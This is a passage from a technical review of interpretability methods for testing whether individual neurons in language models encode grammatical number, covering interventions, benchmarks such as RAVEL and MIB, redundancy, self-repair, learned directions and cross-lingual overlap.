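The actual experiment, on GPT-2 XL, covered six concepts with two tasks each, all of which the unpatched model could solve. For plurals, one task was subject-verb agreement ("We saw the trees, which were") and the other was choosing a pronoun ("The cats ran away because they"). Each task had 256 pairs of prompts. The researchers ranked neurons in three ways and patched various shares of them, from the top 1% up to all of them:

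- by the score of the GPT-4 description, if it named the concept
- by how closely the neuron's activation tracked words for the concept
- at random.

On most tasks, the neurons that the descriptions picked out did about as well as random ones. Numbers were the only exception, and even there the descriptions did far worse than the ranking by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. That is still 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

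The evidence against the descriptions is stronger for verbs and locations than for plurals. About 9% of the descriptions concerned verbs and 4% concerned locations, so the top 1% of neurons could all have had relevant descriptions, and they still did no better than random ones. But only 0.1% concerned plurals. If those neurons are spread evenly over the 48 layers, each layer has about six, so roughly nine in ten of the 64 neurons patched in each layer (the top 1%) would have had descriptions that didn't mention plurals. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 identified plural neurons correctly. The ranking by activation also had an advantage, since the researchers calculated it on the test inputs.

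The failure to find a single sufficient neuron is also weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy only counts pairs on which the answer changes completely. If the preference for *are* is −2 on the singular prompt and an interchange raises it to −1, the model still predicts *is*, so the accuracy is zero even though the neuron has an effect. Accuracy can also be too high. If a task has two possible answers and the researcher pairs prompts at random, half the pairs will have the same answer, and an intervention that does nothing will score 50%.

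High accuracy alone would not establish that a neuron carries the named property. If an interchange turns *is* into *are* on every pair, the neuron may carry plurality or merely promote *are*. A second task, such as choosing between *they* and *it*, helps distinguish these possibilities.

### Descriptions in 2025 and 2026

Later methods need less computation to write and test automatic descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that Paulo and co-workers introduced in 2024. In detection, a language model reads a description and decides which passages contain a token that activates the neuron. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the neuron. Neither test requires the model to predict every activation. Choi and co-workers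 generated several descriptions from different sets of the passages that most strongly activated the neuron, then used the best descriptions to train a smaller open model to write them.

Most of this work describes sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random input vector every time a word appeared, and the scores dropped almost to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer models. *SAEBench* (2025) reports description scores that were only slightly higher for a trained model than for a random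 one, although the trained model did much better on most other measures.

Descriptions of features in random models can be correct. A model with random weights still gives the word *authors* the same input vector each time, so some features will activate on *authors* and little else. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature activates, but not that training produced the feature. These results don't directly apply to neurons, but a researcher can run the same check by describing neurons in a randomly initialised copy of the model.

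Joshi and colleagues classify automatic descriptions as associational evidence because they predict when a feature activates without testing its causal role. They add that interventions cannot determine a feature's meaning either. This is true of any single intervention, but a series of interventions for which rival labels predict different results can at least rule out some of those labels.

### Specificity and RAVEL

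A neuron is specific to grammatical number if changing its activation affects number but no other property. Minimal pairs can't test this well. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 when the subject is plural and by 3 when it is female. Gender stays the same in a pair such as *author* and *authors*, so an interchange transfers only the number signal and the neuron looks specific. Detecting the gender signal requires a source prompt that differs from the base prompt in both number and gender.

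Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark by some of the same researchers who tested GPT-4's descriptions, use source prompts of this kind. For example, Paris and Tokyo differ in continent, country and language. To test whether part of a model carries the continent, the researcher gives that part the activations it has on a sentence about Tokyo and runs two prompts:

- "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with *Asia*.
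- "People in Paris speak" should still continue with *French*.

The benchmark measures this with three scores:

> Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute that get the source's answer
>
> Iso = share of prompts about the other attributes that keep their original answer
>
> Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, physical objects, occupations and verbs. The verbs are the most relevant to linguistic properties, as their attributes include the past tense, the singular form and the pronunciation. The researchers tested several methods on the residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, at the last token of the name or word. They scored each method on entities it had not trained on, and separately on new prompt templates:

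| What the method changes | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Neurons chosen to maximise Cause | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Neurons chosen for both Cause and Iso | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Learned directions, trained for both | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that changes nothing scores about 50%, because its Cause is about 0 and its Iso is about 100%. The chosen groups of neurons therefore did only slightly better than no intervention, and on new templates the first group did no better. The researchers also reported each method's highest test-set score across all 32 layers, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is. The learned directions scored higher, but they combine many neurons, so their scores do not show that any single neuron is specific.

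Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing a city's country also changed its language, even when the researchers trained the method to prevent this. That may be reasonable, because a city that moved from France to Japan would probably have a different language. A low Iso score therefore suggests a polysemantic neuron only if the other attribute shouldn't depend on the target. For example, the choice between *they* and *it* can't test whether a neuron is specific to grammatical number, because the subject's number should affect the pronoun.

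Gender is a better comparison. A researcher could take "The king near the lake" as the base and "The queens near the lake" as the source, then copy one neuron's activation from the source to the base. They would measure the change in the preference for *are* over *is*, and also in the preference for *her* over *his* after "The king near the lake lost". The two preferences may have very different ranges, so it makes sense to divide each change by the change from swapping the whole prompt. If the results are 30% for number and 2% for gender, the neuron is fairly specific to number. If they are 30% and 28%, it may just carry information about which noun is the subject.

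### Nuisance properties

Specificity matters most for properties that are easily confused with the target. For the subject's grammatical number, the main nuisance property is the number of a nearby noun. Khorasani and colleagues tested several ways of editing a model's whole hidden vector to change the subject's number without changing the nuisance property. Some of the test sentences came from Wikipedia, and for these the nuisance property was the number of the last noun in a prepositional phrase, if there was one.

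They trained one probe to read the subject's number and another to read the number of the other noun. The training data kept the two properties roughly independent, so that neither probe could rely on the wrong noun. The researchers then calculated:

> completeness = probability that the subject probe assigns to the intended number after the edit
>
> selectivity = 1 − (change in the other probe's probabilities / largest possible change)
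>
> reliability = harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity

Suppose the probe for the other noun assigns probabilities of 0.8 to singular, 0.1 to plural and 0.1 to no noun before the edit, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after it. The edit has moved 0.3 of the probability from singular to the other two answers. The most it could have moved is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67.

Results from the smallest Pythia model show why both scores are necessary. AlterRep, an older method that changes the part of the vector a linear probe uses, had a completeness of 0.995 but a selectivity of only 0.323. It nearly always changed the subject's number as read by the probe, but it also disturbed the other noun's number. Its reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, was 0.488. Khorasani and colleagues' method had a completeness of 0.934 and a selectivity of 0.854, for a reliability of 0.892.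 The harmonic mean is a better summary than RAVEL's ordinary average because an edit that changes nothing has a completeness, and therefore a reliability, near zero.

However, these scores come from probes, which are weaker evidence than the model's output. Khorasani and colleagues' method also makes the rival label from the start of this section hard to rule out. It moves the vector in the direction that favours the intended verb form over the original. In the last layer, where they made most of their edits, this direction is the difference between the model's output vectors for the two words, such as *are* and *is*. The edit could therefore be promoting a word without changing anything that represents the subject's number. The probe scores may not reveal this, because a last-layer vector that favours *are* usually belongs to a sentence with a plural subject.

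A researcher studying a single neuron can avoid the probes by copying its activation between prompts that differ in only one of the two nouns and measuring the model's output. If the neuron carries the subject's number, copying between prompts with *author* and *authors* should change the verb preference, but copying between prompts with *lake* and *lakes* should not. Repeating the first test with *have* and *has* would check whether the effect is limited to *are*.

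## Handling effects spread over several neurons

If two neurons can each produce the plural verb, removing just one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Researchers can address this by changing several neurons together, but a result for a group is hard to turn into a claim about a single neuron. Some researchers also doubt that neurons are the right thing to test.

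### Causes that back each other up

Mueller describes two forms of this problem, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by a simple counterfactual test, neither rock broke it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

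The "either" model from earlier is a case of overdetermination, which can also be partial in real networks. Suppose neurons A and B both feed a later neuron whose activation levels off at 1. Either alone raises it to 0.95, and both together raise it to 1. Removing A lowers the activation by only 0.05, so A looks trivial even though it can raise the activation to 0.95 by itself.

In preemption, neuron B has no effect while neuron A is active, so a researcher can find B only after removing A. If B compensates fully when A is ablated, the output stays the same. Mueller's claim that ordinary ablation will at least find A is therefore true only if B compensates incompletely.

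Mueller recommends supplying activations as well as removing them, which identifies both neurons in the "either" model but doesn't always work. For example, a "majority" model might output *are* when at least two of three neurons have their plural activation. Supplying one plural activation on a singular prompt doesn't change the verb, and neither does removing one on a plural prompt, because the other two remain. Both tests miss all three neurons, which can be detected only by changing two at a time.

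It is unclear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs in large language models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it, and that the effects of similar neurons usually add up, so that each neuron makes a measurable difference. But redundancy in a looser sense is common, and Tucker and co-workers found it even for syntactic agreement. Mueller also argues that missing some causes is a problem. If models store some properties more redundantly than others, single-neuron tests will systematically miss the more redundant ones.

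### When a chain of effects breaks

A neuron in layer 3 may not affect the verb even if it affects a neuron in layer 7 that does. Mueller retells another of Hall's examples, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

Effects that pass through several neurons can cancel out. For example, a layer 3 neuron might raise the activations of two layer 7 neurons by 1 each. If one of them raises the preference for *are* by 0.5 per unit of activation and the other lowers it by 0.5, the layer 3 neuron has no net effect on the verb, even though it affects both layer 7 neurons and each of them affects the verb.

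Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee a chain holds: the first neuron can set the middle one to any of its values, and every path from the first neuron to the output goes through the middle one. Single neurons will rarely meet either condition, because thousands of others affect the middle neuron and thousands of paths go around it. A researcher who has measured two links should therefore measure the whole chain as well.

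The opposite mistake is to discard every neuron that has no effect on the output, since some may help build the signal that a later neuron uses. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, which can continue a numbered list. Earlier work had found a component in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but not how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that component's activation instead of on the next word. The search found earlier components that respond to particular numbers, then others that respond to sequences of numbers, and then others that respond to increasing sequences.

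A researcher could study a plural neuron in the same way, but many more components will qualify, including some that reflect quirks of the prompts. Mueller's search also turned up components that respond to numbers inside citations.

### Later layers that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports direct evidence that language models compensate for ablations. When the output of one attention layer was removed, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might lead models to develop backups.

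*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a block reads it. Removing one contribution can shorten the vector, and the rescaling then enlarges the remaining contributions. Another part comes from small sets of MLP neurons that partly cancel what earlier components wrote. Suppose an early neuron adds 1.0 to the preference for *are*, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If a researcher removes the early neuron, the later one stops subtracting, and the preference falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

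In this case, 0.3 is the correct indirect effect, and 1.0 is only the neuron's direct contribution to the output. But the same measurement can come from a backup neuron that adds 0.7 only after the first is ablated. The preference again falls by 0.3, although the first neuron had been supplying the full 1.0. A single ablation cannot distinguish these two mechanisms.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed neurons gradually in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models whether statements were true or false. In Llama 3, giving one MLP hidden unit its activation from the paired statement removed 52.7% of the preference for the correct answer. In the other three models, a pair of hidden units had a similar effect.

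The researchers then moved these units in steps from their normal activations to those on the opposite statement, and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions at each step. Of the 81 contributions, 68 changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing until the signal has weakened enough and then switch on. Of those 68, 52 moved against the signal, like the neuron that subtracts 0.7. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two further steps with a typical error of 9% of the range.

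Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition. The evidence is good for this task, but each contribution is an average over hundreds of statements, so a backup that switched on at a different step for each statement could still make the average look like a straight line. The researchers also picked the 81 candidates for promoting or suppressing words related to truth, so the high share of opposing ones may not be typical.

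Two other studies treat backups as a separate mechanism. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that testing components one at a time in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method measures the effect of ablating each component, removes the main components, measures the effects again, and ranks components by how much their effects grew. In GPT-2, this recovered the known backup heads for the names task. But the ranking doesn't establish that these heads were dormant, because an opposing component's contribution also grows when the signal disappears.

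*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two kinds of compensation in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten attention heads that retrieve earlier words, other heads (backup heads) contributed more and more, and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections to the backup heads did not make them contribute more. Because these results are about attention heads, they show that compensation happens but not how often it distorts tests of single neurons.

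### Choosing a group

The simplest way to form a group is to rank neurons by their individual effects and change the top k together. For GPT-2 small with 300 prompts, the ranking takes about 11 million patched runs, and each group size tested adds 300 more. However, several of the top neurons may duplicate one another, and neurons that have an effect only in combination rank too low to be included.

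Greedy selection adds one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the group's effect. Each addition requires a new round of tests, so finding ten neurons takes about 110 million runs. Mueller considers this a reasonable compromise, since testing every pair would take about 200 billion runs.

Greedy selection can mislead researchers because it leaves out duplicate neurons. In the "either" model, a search that supplies plural activations picks A and then stops, because B adds nothing. A researcher might then report that A is the only plural neuron. In the "majority" model, every neuron scores zero in the first round, so the search has no basis for choosing one.

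### Learning which neurons to change

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, used training to search for the whole group at once. They studied a recurrent model with 1,300 hidden units, which Lakretz and co-workers had examined earlier. These units store information from one word to the next, so they are neither MLP hidden units nor residual-stream coordinates. Each unit gets a mask m, which is 0 or 1, and a replacement value b:

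> new activation = (1 − m) × old activation + m × b

Training adjusts the masks and values to reduce this ratio, while limiting how many masks can equal 1:

> P(verb form the model preferred) / P(other verb form)

Gradients can't adjust a mask that is strictly 0 or 1, so during training the masks could also take values in between. An additional penalty discouraged changes to the model's other predictions. De Cao and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if the ratio fell below 1, so that the model switched to the other form. They used the same method to switch pronouns in the sentences about professions from Vig and colleagues' study:

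| Task | Words at which the units change | Success rate | Units changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | Subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 |
| Verb agreement | Every word before the verb | 99.3% | 3.3 |
| Pronoun gender | Subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 |
| Pronoun gender | Every word before the pronoun | 100% | 3.3 |

The search took about half an hour, compared with 3.6 hours or more for an older training method that found larger groups. Trying every set of up to four units would have required about 119 billion tests, before choosing the replacement values.

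These results show that a few units can control the verb, but they are weaker evidence that the same units normally do so. The replacement values were learned in training, and many ended up at or near −1 or 1, the limits of a unit's output in this kind of network. An interchange intervention would have used the units' activations on real sentences.

De Cao and colleagues also conclude that the units have no other discernible role. This fits their finding that, when they changed units at every word, the penalty reduced the disturbance to other predictions from 0.208 to 0.075 without lowering the success rate much. But the agreement sentences drew on pools of only 70 words in total, so a role in other kinds of text could easily go unnoticed.

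### Dividing the credit

Once a researcher has a small group of neurons, they can divide its effect among the members using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a team. The researcher gives the neurons their plural activations one at a time, in a random order, and records how much each one raises the preference for *are*. A neuron's share is its average contribution over all possible orders, and the shares add up to the effect of the whole group.

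The same rule can divide an effect between one neuron and all other paths. In the earlier example with a total effect of 4.0, the neuron contributed 1.0 when changed first and 0.4 when changed last, so its share is 0.7. The other paths contributed 3.6 when changed first and 3.0 when changed last, so their share is 3.3.

For the three small models, where choosing *are* counts as 1 and *is* as 0, the results are:

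| Model | Supplying one neuron alone | Removing one neuron alone | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" (one of two) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "Both" (two of two) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| "Majority" (two of three) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value credits the neurons in the "majority" model, which both individual tests miss. But it gives the same shares for "either" and "both", so a researcher should report the individual tests as well. Computing it exactly for a group of 20 neurons takes about a million runs per prompt, one for each combination. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by sampling some of the orders, but most combinations still mix singular and plural activations in ways that no text produces.

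### What a group result implies about one neuron

If changing 200 neurons together switches a model's prediction from *is* to *are*, some of them may contribute nothing, and others may make *is* more likely. Mueller, Xia and Linzen found neurons with such opposing effects in multilingual BERT, where adding more neurons to the group weakened its effect.

To test the role of one neuron in a group, a researcher can change it alone and then change the rest of the group without it. If changing the neuron alone has a large effect, it doesn't need the others. If changing the others without it doesn't produce the group's effect, the group needs that neuron. If neither result appears, the neuron may contribute nothing, or it may be one of several interchangeable neurons.

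Repeating the search can help to find units that can substitute for each other. When De Cao and colleagues ran the search 25 times, changing the units at every word, three units appeared in every run. Unit 630 appeared in 14 runs, and unit 988 in the equivalent of 11. These counts add up to 25, as we would expect if each run needed one of the two and either would do. This is a guess from the totals, but it would explain why the search often left out unit 988, which Lakretz and colleagues had already identified by ablation.

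A group of neurons can also be specific to grammatical number when none of its members is. Suppose one neuron's activation is number plus topic, and another's is number minus topic. A later layer that adds them together receives twice the number signal and no information about the topic. Copying either neuron's activation alone from a prompt on a different topic would transfer the topic too. Only the sum of the two activations is specific to number, and such a sum is an example of a direction.

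### Why residual-stream coordinates are harder to defend

Mueller and colleagues complain in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that interpretability studies often do not explicitly define their basic causal units. Choosing the neuron as that unit is easier to justify in some parts of a model than in others.

Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, and a plural subject adds (1, 0) to it while a singular one adds nothing. An engineer could rotate every vector in the stream by 45 degrees and adjust the weights so that each block undoes the rotation when it reads the stream and reapplies it when it writes. With some extra adjustments for normalisation, the model would give the same probabilities for every text, but a plural subject would now add (0.71, 0.71), so the model would no longer have a single plural coordinate. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language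 Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) makes the same argument against reading meaning into individual positions in a vector.

Hidden units inside an MLP block cannot be freely mixed, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers therefore say that the hidden units form a privileged basis.

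In a privileged basis, each hidden unit has its own role in the computation, but it may not represent just one property. The architecture doesn't single out individual coordinates of the residual stream, but their measured effects are still real. Ban and colleagues found one coordinate that accounted for 79% of an effect. Training may favour some coordinates, for example because common training methods adjust each weight separately. But anyone who calls such a coordinate the unit of representation should show that it does better than other directions in the same vector.

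### Directions and learned features

Researchers can instead let an algorithm find the direction. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose researchers hypothesize that it adds the first two, stores the sum, and then adds the third. To test whether some part of the network holds that sum, they run the network on 1, 3 and 5, but replace that part's activations with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If that part holds the sum, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. However, there are far too many possible parts to test them all.

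Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces this trial and error with training. For a single direction u of length 1, it changes the vector on the base prompt as follows:

> patched vector = base vector + (source · u − base · u) × u

The dot product (·) measures how far a vector extends along u. If u is (0.6, 0.8), the base vector (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with u, the source vector (4, 2) has a dot product of 4, and the patched vector is (3.2, 2.6). Training adjusts u until the patched model gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts. For grammatical number, the patched model should choose *are* whenever the source prompt has a plural subject.

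Sparse autoencoders learn many directions at once without labels. They convert each vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and rebuild the vector from the few that are active. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders with 32 times as many features as the vectors had coordinates. In Pythia-70M, they found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had the reverse effect.

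The corresponding singular features were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of that mark, and they report similar results in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If they are right, a search for a "singular neuron" could fail even in a model that handles number perfectly. They also found features that were active on plural nouns but had no effect on the verb. They acknowledge that deciding whether an autoencoder has found the model's real units requires human judgement.

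In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues compared several methods for locating a variable in a hidden vector. DAS did best, while autoencoder features were no better than the vector's ordinary coordinates. Learned directions also did better than groups of neurons in RAVEL. But DAS has an advantage over methods that must choose from a fixed list of features, because it trains on examples of the desired answers and can combine coordinates freely. MIB's main tasks (names, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question) do not include grammar.

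Newer methods have changed the ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods, which can capture curved patterns as well as straight directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations region by region, and reports that this outperforms autoencoders and other unsupervised methods and often comes close to supervised ones. The comparison in *MIB* is therefore evidence against the autoencoders it tested, not against learned features in general.

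### Effects that a learned direction can create

The main objection to DAS is that a trained direction may change the output through a path the model does not normally use. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but raising it would increase the model's preference for *are*. Neither coordinate transmits the subject's number to the verb, and patching either one alone does not change the output.

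DAS could still find the direction (0.71, 0.71). The singular vector is (0, 0) and the plural one is (1, 0), so swapping along this direction turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The difference in the first coordinate therefore changes the second, which is 0 in both original vectors, and this change makes the model choose *are*.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in 2023 and called the result an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and co-workers replied that the definition was too broad, because some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and co-workers had trained and evaluated their directions. Ahmad and colleagues still described the question as contested in 2026.

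The reply is reasonable, because a direction that really encodes number can include a part that has no effect on the next layer, so finding such a part does not prove that the effect is artificial. In the example, a stronger sign of an artificial effect is that the second coordinate never varies on ordinary prompts. Researchers can therefore check whether the part of the direction that affects the output also changes with number in unpatched runs.

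Interchanging a single neuron avoids this problem because the neuron only receives values from real prompts, but it can still activate a hidden pathway downstream. More flexible methods are riskier, because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map could perform part of the computation that researchers then attribute to the model.

### The case for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge the belief that neurons are too tangled to be useful. Their study, from the research organisation Transluce, tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It used four sentence structures, with 300 pairs of prompts each for finding neurons and 40 for testing them. The researchers ranked the units, kept the top k and set the rest to their means. They then calculated:

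> faithfulness = (preference with only the top k intact − preference with all ablated) / (normal preference − preference with all ablated)

A perfect group scores 1. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula for the opposite experiment, which ablates the top k neurons and keeps the rest. A perfect group should score 0 on completeness.

About 200 MLP neurons, out of more than 450,000 at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Roughly the same number of autoencoder features was needed for the same result. The completeness score suggests that the other neurons contained no strong backups, because with such backups the model would still have preferred the correct verb after losing the top 200.

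Arora and colleagues attribute the result to two changes from earlier comparisons. They measured neurons before the MLP block's second matrix mixes the hidden units together, whereas earlier work measured them at the block's output. Groups chosen at the output had to be about 100 times larger, as the argument about privileged bases predicts. The researchers also switched to a gradient score that treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers on each prompt. With the older score, integrated gradients, groups of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than groups of autoencoder features.

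Some of the selected neurons seem to track grammatical number. Unit 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and unit 12056 in layer 19 has negative activations on plural subjects in English. Neurons in the middle layers mattered most at the subject and the preposition after it, while very late ones mattered at the last word before the verb. But these labels come from text on which the neurons activate strongly, not from separate interventions. The neuron with the highest score in one structure is hard to label, because it has positive activations on *it* and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

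The agreement result also applies to a group of neurons, and the attention blocks still work normally during the intervention. The result shows that a researcher can control agreement through a small share of MLP neurons without first training an autoencoder, but it does not show that any one of those neurons is solely responsible for representing plurals.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that single neurons can matter. Arora and colleagues scaled one hidden unit in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. A similar test of a supposed plural neuron could compare it with the best learned direction in the same layer. If the direction moves the verb preference by 3.0 and the neuron moves it by 2.8, the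 neuron is a good unit of analysis. If the neuron moves it by only 0.1, it is at most a small part of how that layer represents grammatical number.

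## Testing the link on new sentences, languages and models

An average effect describes only the inputs and model on which it was measured. Suppose that supplying a neuron's plural activation raises the preference for *are* by an average of 0.6 across 300 prompts like "The author near the lake". The same neuron may have a smaller effect in newspaper text, none in French, and a different one in the next version of the model. Statisticians use the term transportability for the problem of determining when an effect measured in one population holds in another, and what we need to know to convert one effect into the other.

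Sometimes the conversion is simple arithmetic. Suppose the neuron raises the preference by 0.8 when the verb directly follows the subject and by 0.1 when a relative clause separates them. If half the prompts are of each type, the average is 0.45. In text where 90% of verbs directly follow their subjects, it should be:

> 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

Reweighting works only if the effect within each type is the same in the new text, and if every type in the new text also occurs in the prompts. The templates give no estimate of the effect for questions such as "Are the authors near the lake?", where the verb comes first. Wilam logs every detail of the generated prompts so that researchers can reweight the results without running the model again. Reweighting cannot predict the effect in a different model, because that model's parameters are different.

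### The order of tests

It makes sense to start close to the original prompts and change one thing at a time. A researcher who goes straight from English templates to French newspapers won't know whether a failure is due to the language or the style.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| New words in the same template | The neuron responds to particular words or tokens |
| New constructions | It matters in only one sentence structure, or at a different token position in others |
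| Natural text | Its effect depends on something the templates held constant |
| Other languages | It tracks an English form, such as the final *s*, or only English agreement |
| Later checkpoints | Training has moved the function to other neurons |
| Fine-tuned versions | Fine-tuning has changed the neuron or the layers that read it |
| Separately trained models | The other model works differently, or its equivalent neuron is somewhere else |

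If the neuron's link to plurals does not hold for new words, constructions or natural text, the label "plural" is wrong or too broad. The claim can still be true, though narrower, if the link does not hold in another language or model, because a neuron can be an English plural neuron in GPT-2 small without having a counterpart anywhere else.

The researcher should also measure the total effect in each new setting. If the model does not choose the right verb in a new construction, there may be no number signal for the neuron to pass on.

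Ideally, the researcher measures the same neuron's effect again in the new setting. Most studies instead repeat the search there and compare the two lists of top neurons. This is less informative, because neurons near the cut-off can easily drop off the list.

### New words, constructions and text

Mueller and colleagues repeated their search for agreement neurons with shorter and more common words, such as *cats* and *see* instead of *managers* and *observe*. In the single-language BERT models, the effects followed nearly the same pattern across layers as before, except in one layer of the French model. In the multilingual models, the two lists of the top 30 residual-stream coordinates overlapped significantly but not completely. Ideally, the lists would be identical if the neurons dealt only with agreement. The researchers acknowledge that particular words may explain a notable part of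 the overlap they found elsewhere. Some of the mismatch could also be sampling noise, since two searches with the same words but different sentences would not produce identical lists.

Code allows a similar test because *for* is a different token after an indent. Wilam identified the neurons that responded most to loops with each token and found that the two sets overlapped by 49%. Sets from two draws of prompts with the same token overlapped by about 84%, so many of these neurons depend on the token as well as on its role.

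For new constructions, the BLiMP results of Kryvosheieva and colleagues show how quickly the overlap falls as the sentences become less alike. These figures are averages over seven models, for the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that responded most to broken grammar:

| Sentences compared | Neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same set | 63% to 95% |
| Two sets on determiner-noun agreement (*those chairs*) | 69% |
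| Two sets on subject-verb agreement | 40% |
| Two sets on pronoun agreement (*themselves*) | 23% |
| Two different types of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| An agreement set and a set on something else | 6% to 8% |
| Chance | 1% |

A neuron selected on one set of subject-verb sentences has only about a 40% chance of being selected on another. All these sentences come from BLiMP's templates, so the chance may be lower for ordinary text.

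Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the BLiMP neurons with those selected on three other collections of English sentence pairs. The overlap was significantly above chance (p = 0.03), but chance was only 1%, so even a small overlap could exceed it. One collection had more natural sentences but only 40 pairs. The neurons selected on its two halves overlapped less with each other than the neurons selected on the whole collection did with the BLiMP neurons, probably because 20 pairs are too few for a reliable search. The comparison also covers only how neurons respond, so it does not show that removing the BLiMP neurons would damage agreement in natural sentences.

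### Overlap across languages

Mueller and colleagues compared the top 30 agreement neurons in English with those in French, German and Dutch. In XGLM, the overlap was significant for every pair of sentence structures. It was no higher when both languages used the same structure, which suggests that the shared neurons handle agreement regardless of sentence structure. In multilingual BERT, the only significant overlaps were between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences in which something separates the subject from the verb. In both models, most agreement neurons were specific to one language.

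A statistically significant overlap can still be very small. XGLM has 25,600 of these neurons, so two random lists of 30 would share 0.035 neurons on average, and sharing even two would be far more than expected by chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models may come from XGLM's left-to-right processing, but the models also differ in size and training.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues made similar comparisons in Gemma, a multilingual model from Google. The neurons for agreement in English overlapped by 9.99% with those for Russian and by 2.22% with those for Chinese. Each language's set is 1% of Gemma's residual-stream coordinates, or about 870 neurons, so English shared about 87 neurons with Russian and about 19 with Chinese, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

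The Chinese figure may have little to do with how Gemma processes different languages. The Chinese sentences test pronouns and classifiers (words that link a numeral to a noun and must suit that noun), and none test verbs. Different types of agreement share few neurons even within English, so some of the gap between Russian and Chinese probably comes from the type of agreement.

A larger comparison avoids this problem by using subject-verb number agreement throughout. Across 90 languages, the overlap in neurons between two languages ranged from zero, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 71.84% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had complete lists of grammatical features for 57 of the languages and used these lists to calculate how similar each pair's grammar was. More similar pairs shared more neurons.

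They conclude that the model organises its grammar according to similarity between languages. But languages with similar grammar often share words and spelling too, and the comparison doesn't separate these influences. The 1,586 pairs are also far from independent, because each language appears in many of them.

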